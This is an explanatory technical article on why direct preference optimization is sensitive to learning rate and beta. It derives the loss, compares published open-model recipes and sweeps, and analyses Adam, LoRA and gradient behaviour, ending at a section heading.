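# Why direct preference objectives are so sensitive to learning rate and beta

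## What do a preference loss, the learning rate and beta each do?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score responses, then has the language model generate text and learn from the scores. DPO trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model or newly generated text.

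Anyone who runs DPO must first choose two hyperparameters, or numbers set by hand: the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, and β (beta), a coefficient in the loss. According to the original paper, DPO would give good results without "significant hyperparameter tuning". But in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert recalls that people took some months to find the right data and settings, "specifically, surprisingly low learning rates". The chat model Zephyr-β then started a wave of DPO-trained models in October 2023. Developers of open models still use DPO, and Lambert's *Lecture 6* lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among the recent examples.

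### Log-probabilities, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products are tiny for anything longer than a phrase, so researchers use the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the log-probability under a model π is

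log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Log-probabilities are measured here in nats. A response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.22 = −0.91 nats. A 200-token response whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.6 has a log-probability of about −102 nats. A change of one nat multiplies or divides the probability of the response by e, about 2.7.

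Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before DPO. It adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the log-probability of example responses to prompts. Its loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is the negative of that log-probability. SFT trains the model to make every response in the dataset more likely, even if the response is bad.

A preference pair adds the missing contrast. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation gives a minimal example, with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue." and the rejected response "green." Real pairs run to hundreds of tokens and often differ in subtler ways. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model writes both responses and people pick the better one. Many later datasets take responses from several models and use a strong model to judge them.

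DPO also needs a reference model to measure change against. This is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, normally the SFT checkpoint (the parameters saved at the end of SFT). Its log-probabilities never change, so a training script can compute them once for the whole dataset.

### From a reward to a loss

The derivation in the original paper starts from the objective of RLHF. Suppose that a function r(x, y) gives every response a reward. The aim is a model π that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference model π₀:

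maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average E is over prompts from the dataset and responses that π generates. The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. For a given prompt, it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over responses from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps π close to π₀ because a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a model that maximizes the reward without a penalty may end up producing a single high-scoring answer.

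This objective has an exact solution. Moving the KL term inside the average and dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) − r(x, y)/β

The last two terms amount to minus the logarithm of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That product is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum over all possible responses, Z(x), repairs this and gives

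π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π\*, so the best model is π\*, which is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

As it stands the formula is of little use, because nobody can afford to sum over every possible response to find Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

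r(x, y) = β · [log π\*(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The derivation then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that relates scores to the outcomes of paired comparisons. Under this model, the probability that a judge prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, and both contain the same intractable term, β · log Z(x), so it cancels.

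What remains depends on four log-probabilities, two from each model. With y⁺ as the chosen response and y⁻ as the rejected one, the margin is

Δ = [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)] − [log π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)]

In words, Δ is the amount by which the gap between chosen and rejected has grown since the reference model. With the model in training in place of π\*, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is σ(βΔ). Making the recorded choices as probable as possible means minimizing, on average over the pairs, the DPO loss:

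loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Here is the calculation for one invented pair, with β = 0.1.

| Log-probability in nats | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | −120 | −110 | −10 |
| Model after some training | −118 | −113 | −5 |

At the start of training the model is identical to the reference model, so Δ = 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 for any pair and any β. After the training in the table, Δ = −5 − (−10) = 5, βΔ = 0.5, σ(0.5) = 0.62 and the loss is 0.474. The loss has fallen even though the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, because the loss depends on how much the gap between their log-probabilities has changed, not on its sign. It doesn't depend on the absolute levels either. Log-probabilities of −125 for the chosen response and −120 for the rejected one would give the same margin and the same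 loss, although both responses would be less likely than before.

### What beta promises

At the optimum of the RLHF objective, Δ equals the difference between the two rewards divided by β. If 73% of judges prefer the chosen response in a pair, the reward difference is one, so the optimal model has widened the gap by 10 nats with β = 0.1 and by 100 nats with β = 0.01. A larger β penalizes distance from the reference model more heavily, so the optimum lies closer to that model. Hugging Face's documentation summarizes this as "Higher β means less deviation from the reference model". Rafailov and colleagues used β in this way in an experiment on generating positive film reviews. They trained models with β between 0.05 and 5, tested each one every 100 steps until convergence, and plotted the reward against the KL divergence.

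All of this describes where the loss is lowest, but a run that stops after one epoch (one pass through the dataset) may end far from that point. Lambert writes that DPO steps exactly to the solution that β sets, which is a fair description of the target but too strong for a run of finite length. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) held the learning rate fixed and varied β. The smallest values left the model almost where it had started, even though their optimum lies farthest away, because β also affects the size of the gradient.

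The 73% above assumes many judges who sometimes disagree, but a typical dataset contains each pair once, with one label. For such a pair taken alone, −log σ(βΔ) keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum, whatever positive value β takes. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) relays a similar warning from Azar and colleagues that, without a separately learned reward function, DPO loses a source of restraint and may drift towards models that always give the same answer. Pairs share one set of parameters, so they limit each other's margins to some extent. But in practice the margin stays finite in large part because training ends, and how far the model has moved by then depends on the number and size of the steps.

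### The learning rate and the optimizer

At each training step, the software computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The optimizer then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, written η, scales the move. Typical values are small and written in scientific notation, where 1e-6 is one millionth. The learning rate is not part of the loss, so it doesn't change which model is optimal, but it does affect the path training takes and where it ends. The gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters, and a long step can overshoot the region where that description holds. Many recipes therefore vary η during a run. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, raised it from zero to its full value over the first 150 steps.

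Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest optimizer. With θ for the parameters and g for the gradient on a randomly drawn batch, its rule is

θ ← θ − η · g

Under SGD, the length of each step is proportional to the gradient. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the gradient by ten, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. A learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the loss.

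Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for every parameter, m of the recent gradients and v of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, the update is

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, 1e-8 by default, that prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient is 0.001 at every step, m/√v is 1 and the parameter moves by η. If the gradient is 10 at every step, the parameter also moves by η. If the gradient keeps changing sign from batch to batch, m shrinks towards zero while v does not, and the steps become shorter. Rescaling the whole loss has no effect as long as the gradients stay large compared with ε. Kingma and Ba point out that η is therefore roughly an upper limit on how far any parameter moves in one step: a thousand steps at 1e-6 can shift a parameter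 by about 0.001 at most, and a thousand steps at 3e-5 by about 0.03. (Adam has two settings of its own named β₁ and β₂, which control the running averages and have nothing to do with the β of DPO.)

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, a variant of Adam that separates the gradient step from weight decay, which slightly shrinks all parameters towards zero. Hugging Face's DPO software uses AdamW by default. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, an older method that also divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size.

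DPO has the form of binary classification with a single input, βΔ, and Rafailov and colleagues call it a "simple classification loss". But it is often trained at a much lower learning rate than SFT. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with a learning rate of 3e-5 for SFT and built their DPO search around 1e-6 to 4e-6. Even with these lower rates, the worst combinations of learning rate and β left the model below the SFT checkpoint it started from.

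## Which learning rates and betas do open recipes use?

Several developers of open models publish the settings of every training stage, so the gap between the two learning rates can be looked up. The table below covers seven projects. One is the 2023 work by Rafailov and colleagues, who tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, trained four of the others: Tülu 2 (Ivison and colleagues, 2023), the first OLMo (Groeneveld and colleagues, 2024), Tülu 3 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Zephyr and SmolLM3 come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains widely used training software. The settings for SmolLM3 are from *The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025).

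The ratio is the SFT learning rate divided by the preference learning rate. Batch size is the number of preference pairs per step, B stands for billions of parameters, and a dash marks a missing value.

| Model | SFT rate | Preference rate | Ratio | β | Loss | Batch size | Epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original DPO runs (2023) | – | 1e-6 | – | 0.1; 0.5 for summaries | DPO | 64 | – |
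| Zephyr 7B (2023) | 2e-5 | 5e-7 | 40 | 0.1 | DPO | 32 | 3 |
| Tülu 2 7B and 13B (2023) | 2e-5 | 5e-7 | 40 | 0.1 | DPO | 32 | 3 |
| Tülu 2 70B (2023) | 1e-5 | 5e-7 | 20 | 0.1 | DPO | 32 | 3 |
| OLMo 7B (2024) | 2e-6 | 5e-7 | 4 | 0.1 | DPO | – | 3 |
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | 5e-6 | 5e-7 | 10 | 5 | Length-normalized DPO | 128 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 70B (2024) | 2e-6 | 2e-7 | 10 | 5 | Length-normalized DPO | 128 | 1 |
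| SmolLM3 3B (2025) | 2e-5 | 1e-6 | 20 | 0.1 | APO-zero | – | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B (2025) | 8e-5 | 1e-6 | 80 | 5 | Length-normalized DPO | 128 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | 5e-5 | 8e-8 | 625 | 5 | Length-normalized DPO | 128 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | 5e-5 and 1e-4 | 7e-8 | about 710 and 1,430 | 5 | Length-normalized DPO | 128 | 1 |

Olmo 3 Think 32B has two SFT learning rates because the team ran SFT at both and averaged the weights of the two models. SmolLM3's β is the best value from a sweep described below, and its single epoch comes from an earlier comparison of losses.

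The usual numbers come from recipes published in 2023 and 2024, which are now dated. Zephyr, Tülu 2 and the first OLMo all used a learning rate of 5e-7, β = 0.1 and three epochs for preference training. But their SFT learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten, so the ratio of SFT rate to preference rate ranges from 4 to 40.

Tülu 3's 8B model kept Tülu 2's preference learning rate of 5e-7, but its SFT rate dropped from 2e-5 to 5e-6. Lambert and colleagues had noticed that their SFT software averaged the loss over tokens differently depending on how it split up a batch. Some configurations gave every example the same weight regardless of its length, while others gave every token the same weight. They switched to summing the loss over tokens, tried several learning rates on Tülu 2's data, and found that 5e-6 worked best. The ratio of the SFT rate to the preference rate therefore fell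 from 40 to 10 entirely because of changes to SFT.

For its preference stage, Tülu 3 switched to length-normalized DPO, which divides each response's log-probabilities by its number of tokens, so β = 5 has about the same weight for a 50-token response as β = 0.1 has in plain DPO. Tülu 3 also trained for one epoch instead of three and raised the batch size to 128. With 271,409 pairs, the 8B run took about 2,100 steps.

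The seven projects are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because only three groups ran them and each group borrowed from earlier work. Lambert and colleagues explored settings that previous papers had suggested, and Ettinger and colleagues trained for one epoch because Tülu 3 had done so. The agreement on 5e-7 in the early recipes may reflect copying as much as testing. Sweeps, in which a team repeats a run with different values of one setting, are more informative.

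### Raising and lowering the learning rate

SmolLM3 can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first, which is called extended thinking. Its learning-rate sweep is unusually useful because every trained model has two scores, one for each mode. Hugging Face started each run from the same SFT checkpoint, which had been trained at a learning rate of 2e-5, and tried preference-training rates from 1e-7 to 1e-5, or from 1/200 to 1/2 of the SFT rate.

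With extended thinking, SmolLM3 improved on its SFT checkpoint at learning rates about ten times smaller than the SFT rate, and all higher rates gave worse results. Without extended thinking, the results were steadier and 5e-6 was best. But most of its advantage came from a single coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench v4, so the team chose 1e-6 for the final model. They advise searching rates 5 to 20 times smaller than the SFT rate, where they expect the best value to lie. For SmolLM3 that range is 1e-6 to 4e-6, which puts the final choice at the lower end and 5e-6 just above the upper end.

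The SmolLM3 sweeps almost certainly used APO-zero rather than plain DPO. APO-zero is a relative of DPO that scores the chosen and rejected responses separately instead of looking only at the difference between them. Hugging Face had compared several preference losses before the sweeps, and APO-zero raised the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, by 15 to 20 percentage points over the SFT checkpoint. It also did best overall on tests further from the training data, and the team kept it for the rest of their experiments. The sweeps are therefore good evidence about APO-zero but weaker evidence about DPO itself.

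The SFT rate of 2e-5 is also an uncertain reference point. In a separate sweep of the SFT stage, Hugging Face got better overall results at 3e-6 and 1e-5 than at larger values, and scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, dropped sharply above 1e-5. If the team had used 3e-6 for SFT and still preferred 1e-6 for the next stage, the ratio would have been 3.

For the 70B version of Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues tried several preference rates on two mixtures of preference data. The scores are averages over a set of benchmarks:

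| Learning rate | First mixture | Second mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5e-7 | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2e-7 | 71.17 | 74.35 |
| 1.5e-7 | 71.12 | – |
| 1e-7 | 71.06 | – |

The higher rate scores better on the first mixture and worse on the second. The team used the second mixture for the released model, so they chose 2e-7. Three SFT runs of the 70B model that differed only in their random seed scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Nobody reported the same check for the preference stage, but if its spread is similar, the 1.6-point lead on the first mixture means little. The 3.2-point gap on the second is harder to attribute to chance. On the first mixture, results hardly change below 2e-7, so setting the rate too low did little harm in this small search.

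An earlier set of Tülu 3 experiments covers more settings. The team took an early SFT checkpoint and trained it on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models that GPT-4 had scored. These are the runs with length-normalized DPO, all with a batch size of 32:

| Learning rate | β | Epochs | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT checkpoint | – | – | 55.7 |
| 5e-7 | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
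| 5e-7 | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 5e-7 | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 5e-7 | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 1e-7 | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5e-7 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

A run with a learning rate of 5e-7, β = 5 and three epochs scored 2.3 points below the checkpoint it started from. Cutting the learning rate to 1e-7 produced a gain of 0.4 points over that checkpoint, while keeping the original rate and stopping after one epoch produced a gain of 1.6. Both changes reduce the total distance that the optimizer can move the parameters. A learning rate that is too high for three epochs may therefore be fine for one, so a recipe needs to report the number of steps along with the rate.

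The same experiments included one run of plain DPO with the same settings as Zephyr and Tülu 2: a learning rate of 5e-7, β = 0.1, three epochs and a batch size of 32. Starting from the new checkpoint, it scored 55.2, half a point below the checkpoint itself. Two runs of SimPO, a variant without a reference model, scored 51.8 and 52.9. Two runs of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, scored 54.5 and 55.5. Lambert and colleagues concluded that only length-normalized DPO beat the SFT checkpoint, and they tuned it further. This was a sensible way to pick a method for a release, but the comparison was unfair because length-normalized DPO had six runs to plain DPO's one. If its only run had been the one with β = 2, length-normalized DPO would have looked like the worst method.

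### Raising and lowering beta

The table above also includes a sweep over β. With a learning rate of 5e-7 and three epochs, the average score rises from 46.8 at β = 2 to 53.4, 55.2 and finally 55.7 at β = 15. The SFT checkpoint also scores 55.7, so training lost almost nine points at β = 2, which is a lot for this stage, and gained nothing at β = 15. Raising β protected the model from a learning rate or number of epochs that was too high, but lowering either one at β = 5 gave a higher score than any of the three-epoch runs at 5e-7.

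For SmolLM3, Hugging Face tested β values from 0.01 to 0.99. A β of 0.1 gave the best scores both with and without extended thinking, and it improved on the SFT checkpoint. Lower values left the model worse than that checkpoint. Without extended thinking, performance was stable across several values of β.

However, the playbook explains β the wrong way round. A larger β penalizes distance from the reference model more heavily, but the playbook says that low values keep the model close to the reference and high values let it match the preference data more closely. Its conclusion that fitting the preferences helps more than staying close to the reference model rests on this mistake. The measurements don't depend on this explanation, and they show that β = 0.1 worked and smaller values did harm, as one would expect if small values let the model drift too far.

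Hugging Face suggests exploring β between 0.01 and 0.5, and warns that higher values might erase abilities that its tests did not measure. But the sweep found damage at the low end of that range, so someone with only a few runs would do better to start at 0.1 and go up.

Apart from these two sweeps, open recipes offer little evidence about β. The original DPO paper used 0.5 for summaries and 0.1 elsewhere. The Olmo 3 team fixed β at 5 while searching over other settings. One value appears in five rows of the table but may have been tuned only once, for an 8B model. The sweeps also change one setting at a time, so they don't show whether a different β would need a different learning rate. A later section covers denser grids over both settings.

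### Rates of 1e-7 and below

The two Olmo 3 Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, have the lowest learning rates in the table. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, used 1e-6. The 7B Think and Instruct models have the same loss, β, batch size and number of epochs, but the Instruct model's preference learning rate is 12.5 times the Think model's.

The Think and Instruct models started from different checkpoints and trained on different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cause. For Think, Ettinger and colleagues took each chosen response from a strong reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, and each rejected one from a much weaker model of the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. The Instruct data included such pairs without the reasoning, pairs ranked by a GPT-4.1 judge, and some multi-turn conversations. However, within a single model, SmolLM3, high learning rates also hurt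 extended thinking but not direct answers. Because two teams have seen this pattern, long reasoning is a plausible cause.

The SmolLM3 preference data came from the same two Qwen3 models, so pairing a strong model with a weak one cannot by itself explain why one team settled on a learning rate of 1e-6 and the other on 8e-8.

In Olmo 3, DPO used a much lower learning rate than the stages before and after it. The 7B model's learning rate peaked at 3e-4 in pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. It was 5e-5 in Think SFT and 8e-8 in DPO, then rose to 1e-6 in the final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The 32B model used 2e-6 for reinforcement learning, almost 30 times its DPO rate. Because the rate rises again after DPO, a gradual decline over training doesn't explain why the DPO rate is so low.

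The ratios of 625 and more are partly due to large SFT batches, which give a less noisy gradient and so usually allow a higher learning rate. Olmo 3 packed many examples into each SFT batch, for a total of about 1 million tokens at 7B and 4 million at 32B. Tülu 3 used SFT batches of 128 examples with at most 4,096 tokens each, or at most about 524,000 tokens per batch. Both projects used preference batches of 128 pairs, so some of the growth in the ratio from Tülu 3 to Olmo 3 comes from the larger SFT batches.

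But the learning rates for preference tuning the Think models are also low in absolute terms. Ettinger and colleagues chose them by tuning the learning rate alongside the number of preference pairs. They found that performance improves up to a point that depends on the task, after which more training hurts, so they call early stopping important for good preference tuning. They settled on 150,000 pairs for the 7B Think model, 200,000 for the 32B one and 260,000 for Instruct. At 32B, the full sweep of learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run, plus several days of delays from an unstable cluster.

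SmolLM3 was less sensitive to the amount of data. Hugging Face tried between 2,000 and 340,000 pairs, and performance was stable except for some decline in extended thinking above 100,000 pairs. That decline was milder than the effect of a wrong learning rate. The final run used 169,000 pairs.

Rates this low predate Olmo 3. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak model's responses over those of an even weaker one. In their main experiment, they trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint with length-normalized DPO on pairs from two small Qwen models, trying learning rates of 5e-8, 7e-8, 1e-7 and 5e-7 with β = 5 and β = 10. For the analysis of 21 further datasets, they used only the three lower rates. In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, they went as low as 1e-8, after preliminary runs in which lower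 rates had generally done better for both DPO and SFT.

The grids list the learning rates the team tried, but not which one worked best in each case. The checkpoint's SFT rate was 5e-6, so the analysis grid corresponds to ratios between 50 and 100. The best model from the main experiment averaged 63.4 on eleven benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for the SFT checkpoint. The official DPO version of Tülu 3, whose data was made using much stronger models, averaged 63.0.

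Part of the difference from Tülu 3's rate of 5e-7 disappears once the number of steps is taken into account. Geng and colleagues used a batch size of 32 instead of 128. A full pass through their 264,806 pairs takes about 8,300 steps, against 2,100 for Tülu 3 8B. Because Adam limits each step, the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough ceiling on how far a parameter can move (the schedules lower it, but by similar factors in these runs):

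| Run | Peak rate | Steps | Rate × steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5e-7 | 2,100 | 0.0011 |
| Delta learning, full dataset, at 1e-7 | 1e-7 | 8,300 | 0.0008 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 1e-6 | 2,000 | 0.0020 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 8e-8 | 1,200 | 0.0001 |

By this measure, a run at 1e-7 with small batches is close to Tülu 3, and only the Olmo 3 Think model differs much, with a ceiling about a tenth of Tülu 3's and a twentieth of the Instruct model's. The calculation is crude, since gradients from small batches are noisier and more of the movement cancels out. But it explains why two recipes whose learning rates differ by a factor of five may have nearly the same effect.

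Geng and colleagues also searched over dataset size and found that training on a subset was typically slightly better than using all the pairs. Following Tülu 3, they then repeated the best configuration with five random seeds and kept the best run. Their headline score is therefore the best of many attempts, and a single run with the same settings should usually score a little lower.

### Why LoRA runs quote larger rates

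All the runs in the first table update every parameter of the model. Many people with less hardware use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead, with learning rates that look far too high next to these recipes. In its DPO documentation, Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5 for LoRA and similar methods, compared with the software's default of 1e-6.

The difference comes from what the learning rate multiplies. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

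W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, often between 8 and 64, and α is a fixed scaling factor. At the start, A contains small random numbers and B contains only zeros, so the added term is zero and the model behaves exactly as before.

In the first step of full fine-tuning with Adam, a consistent gradient moves an entry of W by about η. In LoRA, it moves an entry of B by about η, and this change is multiplied by A before it affects the weights. If r = 16, α/r = 1 and the entries of A are about 0.01 in size, each entry of W′ changes by a sum of 16 terms, each about 0.01 · η in size. The sum is 0.16 · η if all the terms have the same sign, and typically about 0.04 · η if the signs are random. The same learning rate therefore changes the weights between 6 and 25 times less than in full fine-tuning, and a larger rate makes up for this.

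The factor changes during training because, as B grows, changes to A start to matter too, and the added term can grow faster than it did in the first step. Doubling α doubles the effect of every change to B. LoRA also concentrates its changes in a few directions, so a small average change per weight can still alter the output noticeably. A LoRA learning rate therefore means little without r and α, and it doesn't carry over to full fine-tuning. If a LoRA run that works at 1e-5 updated all the weights instead, its learning rate would be ten times that of SmolLM3 or Olmo 3 Instruct.

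SFT still uses a higher learning rate than preference training when both use LoRA. Hugging Face's documentation suggests about 1e-4 for SFT with LoRA, ten times the rate it suggests for DPO. Both rates have to come from the same method, because comparing a full fine-tuning rate for SFT with a LoRA rate for DPO can hide the gap.

### How far the ten-times rule holds

A preference learning rate about ten times smaller than the SFT rate is commonly recommended, and Hugging Face reports that this rule held for SmolLM3. Its playbook traces the rule to experience with projects such as Zephyr, although the preference rate in Zephyr's published recipe is 40 times smaller than the SFT rate.

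Every recipe in the table that lists both learning rates uses a lower one for the preference stage, as the rule recommends, but the reduction is often not the rule's factor of 10. Of the ten rows with a ratio, the two for Tülu 3 match the rule exactly and two more have a ratio of 20. The other six fall outside the range of 5 to 20 that Hugging Face recommends searching, five of them above it and only the first OLMo below it. In these recipes, 10 is therefore closer to a minimum than to a typical value.

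The spread arises partly because the SFT rate is a poor guide to the preference rate. SFT rates in the table run from 2e-6 to 1e-4, a factor of 50, and depend on batch size, how the software averages the loss and how carefully people tuned them. The preference rates run from 7e-8 to 1e-6, a factor of about 14, so a search between 5e-8 and 1e-6 would have covered every recipe in the table without using the SFT rate. That range is not universal, though. For Qwen3 models, Mahadik and colleagues centred their search between 1e-6 and 4e-6, which is at or above the table's maximum but fits the ten-times rule well, given their SFT rate of 3e-5.

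The rule works best as a first guess at the top of a sweep, with most of the other runs at lower rates. For the first OLMo, it gives 2e-7, less than half the recipe's rate. The Tülu 3 results on the first 70B mixture suggest that setting the rate too low by this much does little harm. For Olmo 3 Think 7B, the rule gives 5e-6, about 60 times the rate the team chose after its sweep.

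## Why does a preference loss need smaller steps than supervised fine-tuning?

DPO's need for smaller steps than SFT probably has more to do with the distance each loss has to cover, and with what happens when a step goes too far, than with gradient size. DPO's gradient is often much larger than SFT's, but Adam cancels most of the difference.

### The two gradients

The DPO loss for one pair, −log σ(βΔ), depends on the model's parameters only through the margin Δ. The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z), so the loss changes with Δ at a rate of −βσ(−βΔ). The reference model is frozen, so its two log-probabilities add nothing to the gradient of Δ. By the chain rule,

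∇loss (DPO) = −βσ(−βΔ) · [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

For SFT on a response y with T tokens, software usually averages the loss over the tokens, which gives

∇loss (SFT) = −(1/T) · ∇log π(y | x)

Both formulas contain ∇log π, the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely. SFT follows this direction for one response, while DPO follows it for the chosen response and moves against it for the rejected one, with equal weight. The SFT weight stays at 1/T, while the DPO weight starts at β/2, because σ(0) = 1/2, and shrinks as the margin grows. If the margin turns negative, the DPO weight rises towards β.

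### Sums and averages over tokens

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the weight in front of ∇log π applies to every token. At the start of training the weights are:

| Tokens per response | SFT, averaged over tokens | DPO, β = 0.1 | Length-normalized DPO, β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

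For 500-token responses, plain DPO weights each token's gradient 25 times as heavily as SFT does. The factor is βT/2, where T is the response length in tokens, so it reaches 250 for a 5,000-token chain of reasoning. Length-normalized DPO keeps the factor at 2.5 for any length.

Under SGD, where steps are proportional to the gradient, DPO would need a learning rate 25 times lower just to give each token the same push as in supervised fine-tuning. This isn't a full explanation, even though 25 is well within the range of ratios in published recipes.

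But the Tülu 3 recipe contradicts this explanation. Lambert and colleagues summed the SFT loss over tokens and averaged the log-probabilities in DPO, the reverse of the usual arrangement. If gradient size explained why DPO needs smaller steps, they would have needed a higher learning rate for DPO than for SFT, but they used one ten times lower.

### What Adam cancels

If a constant c multiplies the loss, Adam's running averages m (of the gradients) and v (of their squares) grow by factors of c and c². The step becomes

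η · cm / (c√v + ε) = η · m / (√v + ε/c)

so c survives only next to the tiny constant ε. Kruzhilov derived this for β and estimated how small β must be before ε halves the step. At the start of two LoRA runs, the answer was about 1e-5 for the language model Mamba-2 2.7B and 7e-7 for Qwen3 4B, and both values fell as training went on. Typical values of β, between 0.01 and 0.2, are at least 900 times larger, so ε hardly matters in ordinary runs.

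Experiments at equal learning rates agree with the formula. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with SFT and with DPO, using AdamW for 600 steps with a batch size of 8. The table gives the distance between the initial and final weights as a fraction of the initial weights' norm (overall size).

| Learning rate | SFT | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
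| 5e-7 | 0.0013 | 0.00032 |
| 5e-6 | 0.0060 | 0.0029 |
| 5e-5 | 0.037 | 0.030 |

DPO moved the weights less than supervised fine-tuning at every learning rate, by a factor of between 1.2 and 4, so Adam did not turn DPO's larger gradient into larger weight changes. DPO also moved the weights less in single runs of a 7B model at the two lower rates. A likely reason is that DPO's gradient is noisier. It is a difference between two similar terms, so its sign may change more often from batch to batch, and Adam takes shorter steps when that happens.

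The two terms cancel most where the responses share tokens. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, compared gradient vectors in five models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of the entries were near zero for DPO, compared with 4% to 20% for SFT. Their DPO vector includes a factor of β, so if they used the same cut-off for both, that factor explains some of the difference.

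Adam can take a full-sized step even when the gradient is near zero, so a high learning rate probably also changes the many parameters that have little to do with the difference between the two responses.

Adam doesn't fully cancel changes in gradient scale during a run. With default settings, v, its running average of squared gradients, reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps. It therefore adjusts slowly, and a sudden large gradient can move a parameter by up to about three times the learning rate. While training a 1B model with plain DPO, Shiromani saw the gradient norm jump to 727 at step 558, compared with a median of 32. By step 600, 1% of the positions in the test text accounted for 93% of the estimated change in the model's predictions.

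That run didn't use gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, often 1. The median norm was 32, so a limit of 1 would have shrunk nearly every gradient. The spike would have lost its extra influence, but the typical Adam step would have stayed about the same length, because Adam also cancels out a reduction by a constant factor. Clipping therefore protects against spikes but doesn't make a high learning rate safe.

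Adam also weakens the effect of the DPO loss's shrinking gradient. The loss scales each pair's gradient by σ(−βΔ), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 when βΔ reaches 2. Under SGD, the updates would shrink to about a quarter of their original length if nothing else changed. Under Adam, they would shrink at first, then grow back over the next thousand steps or so as v adjusts, unless the gradient had become noisier in the meantime. This follows from the formulas, but none of these studies measured it directly.

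### How far the model has to move

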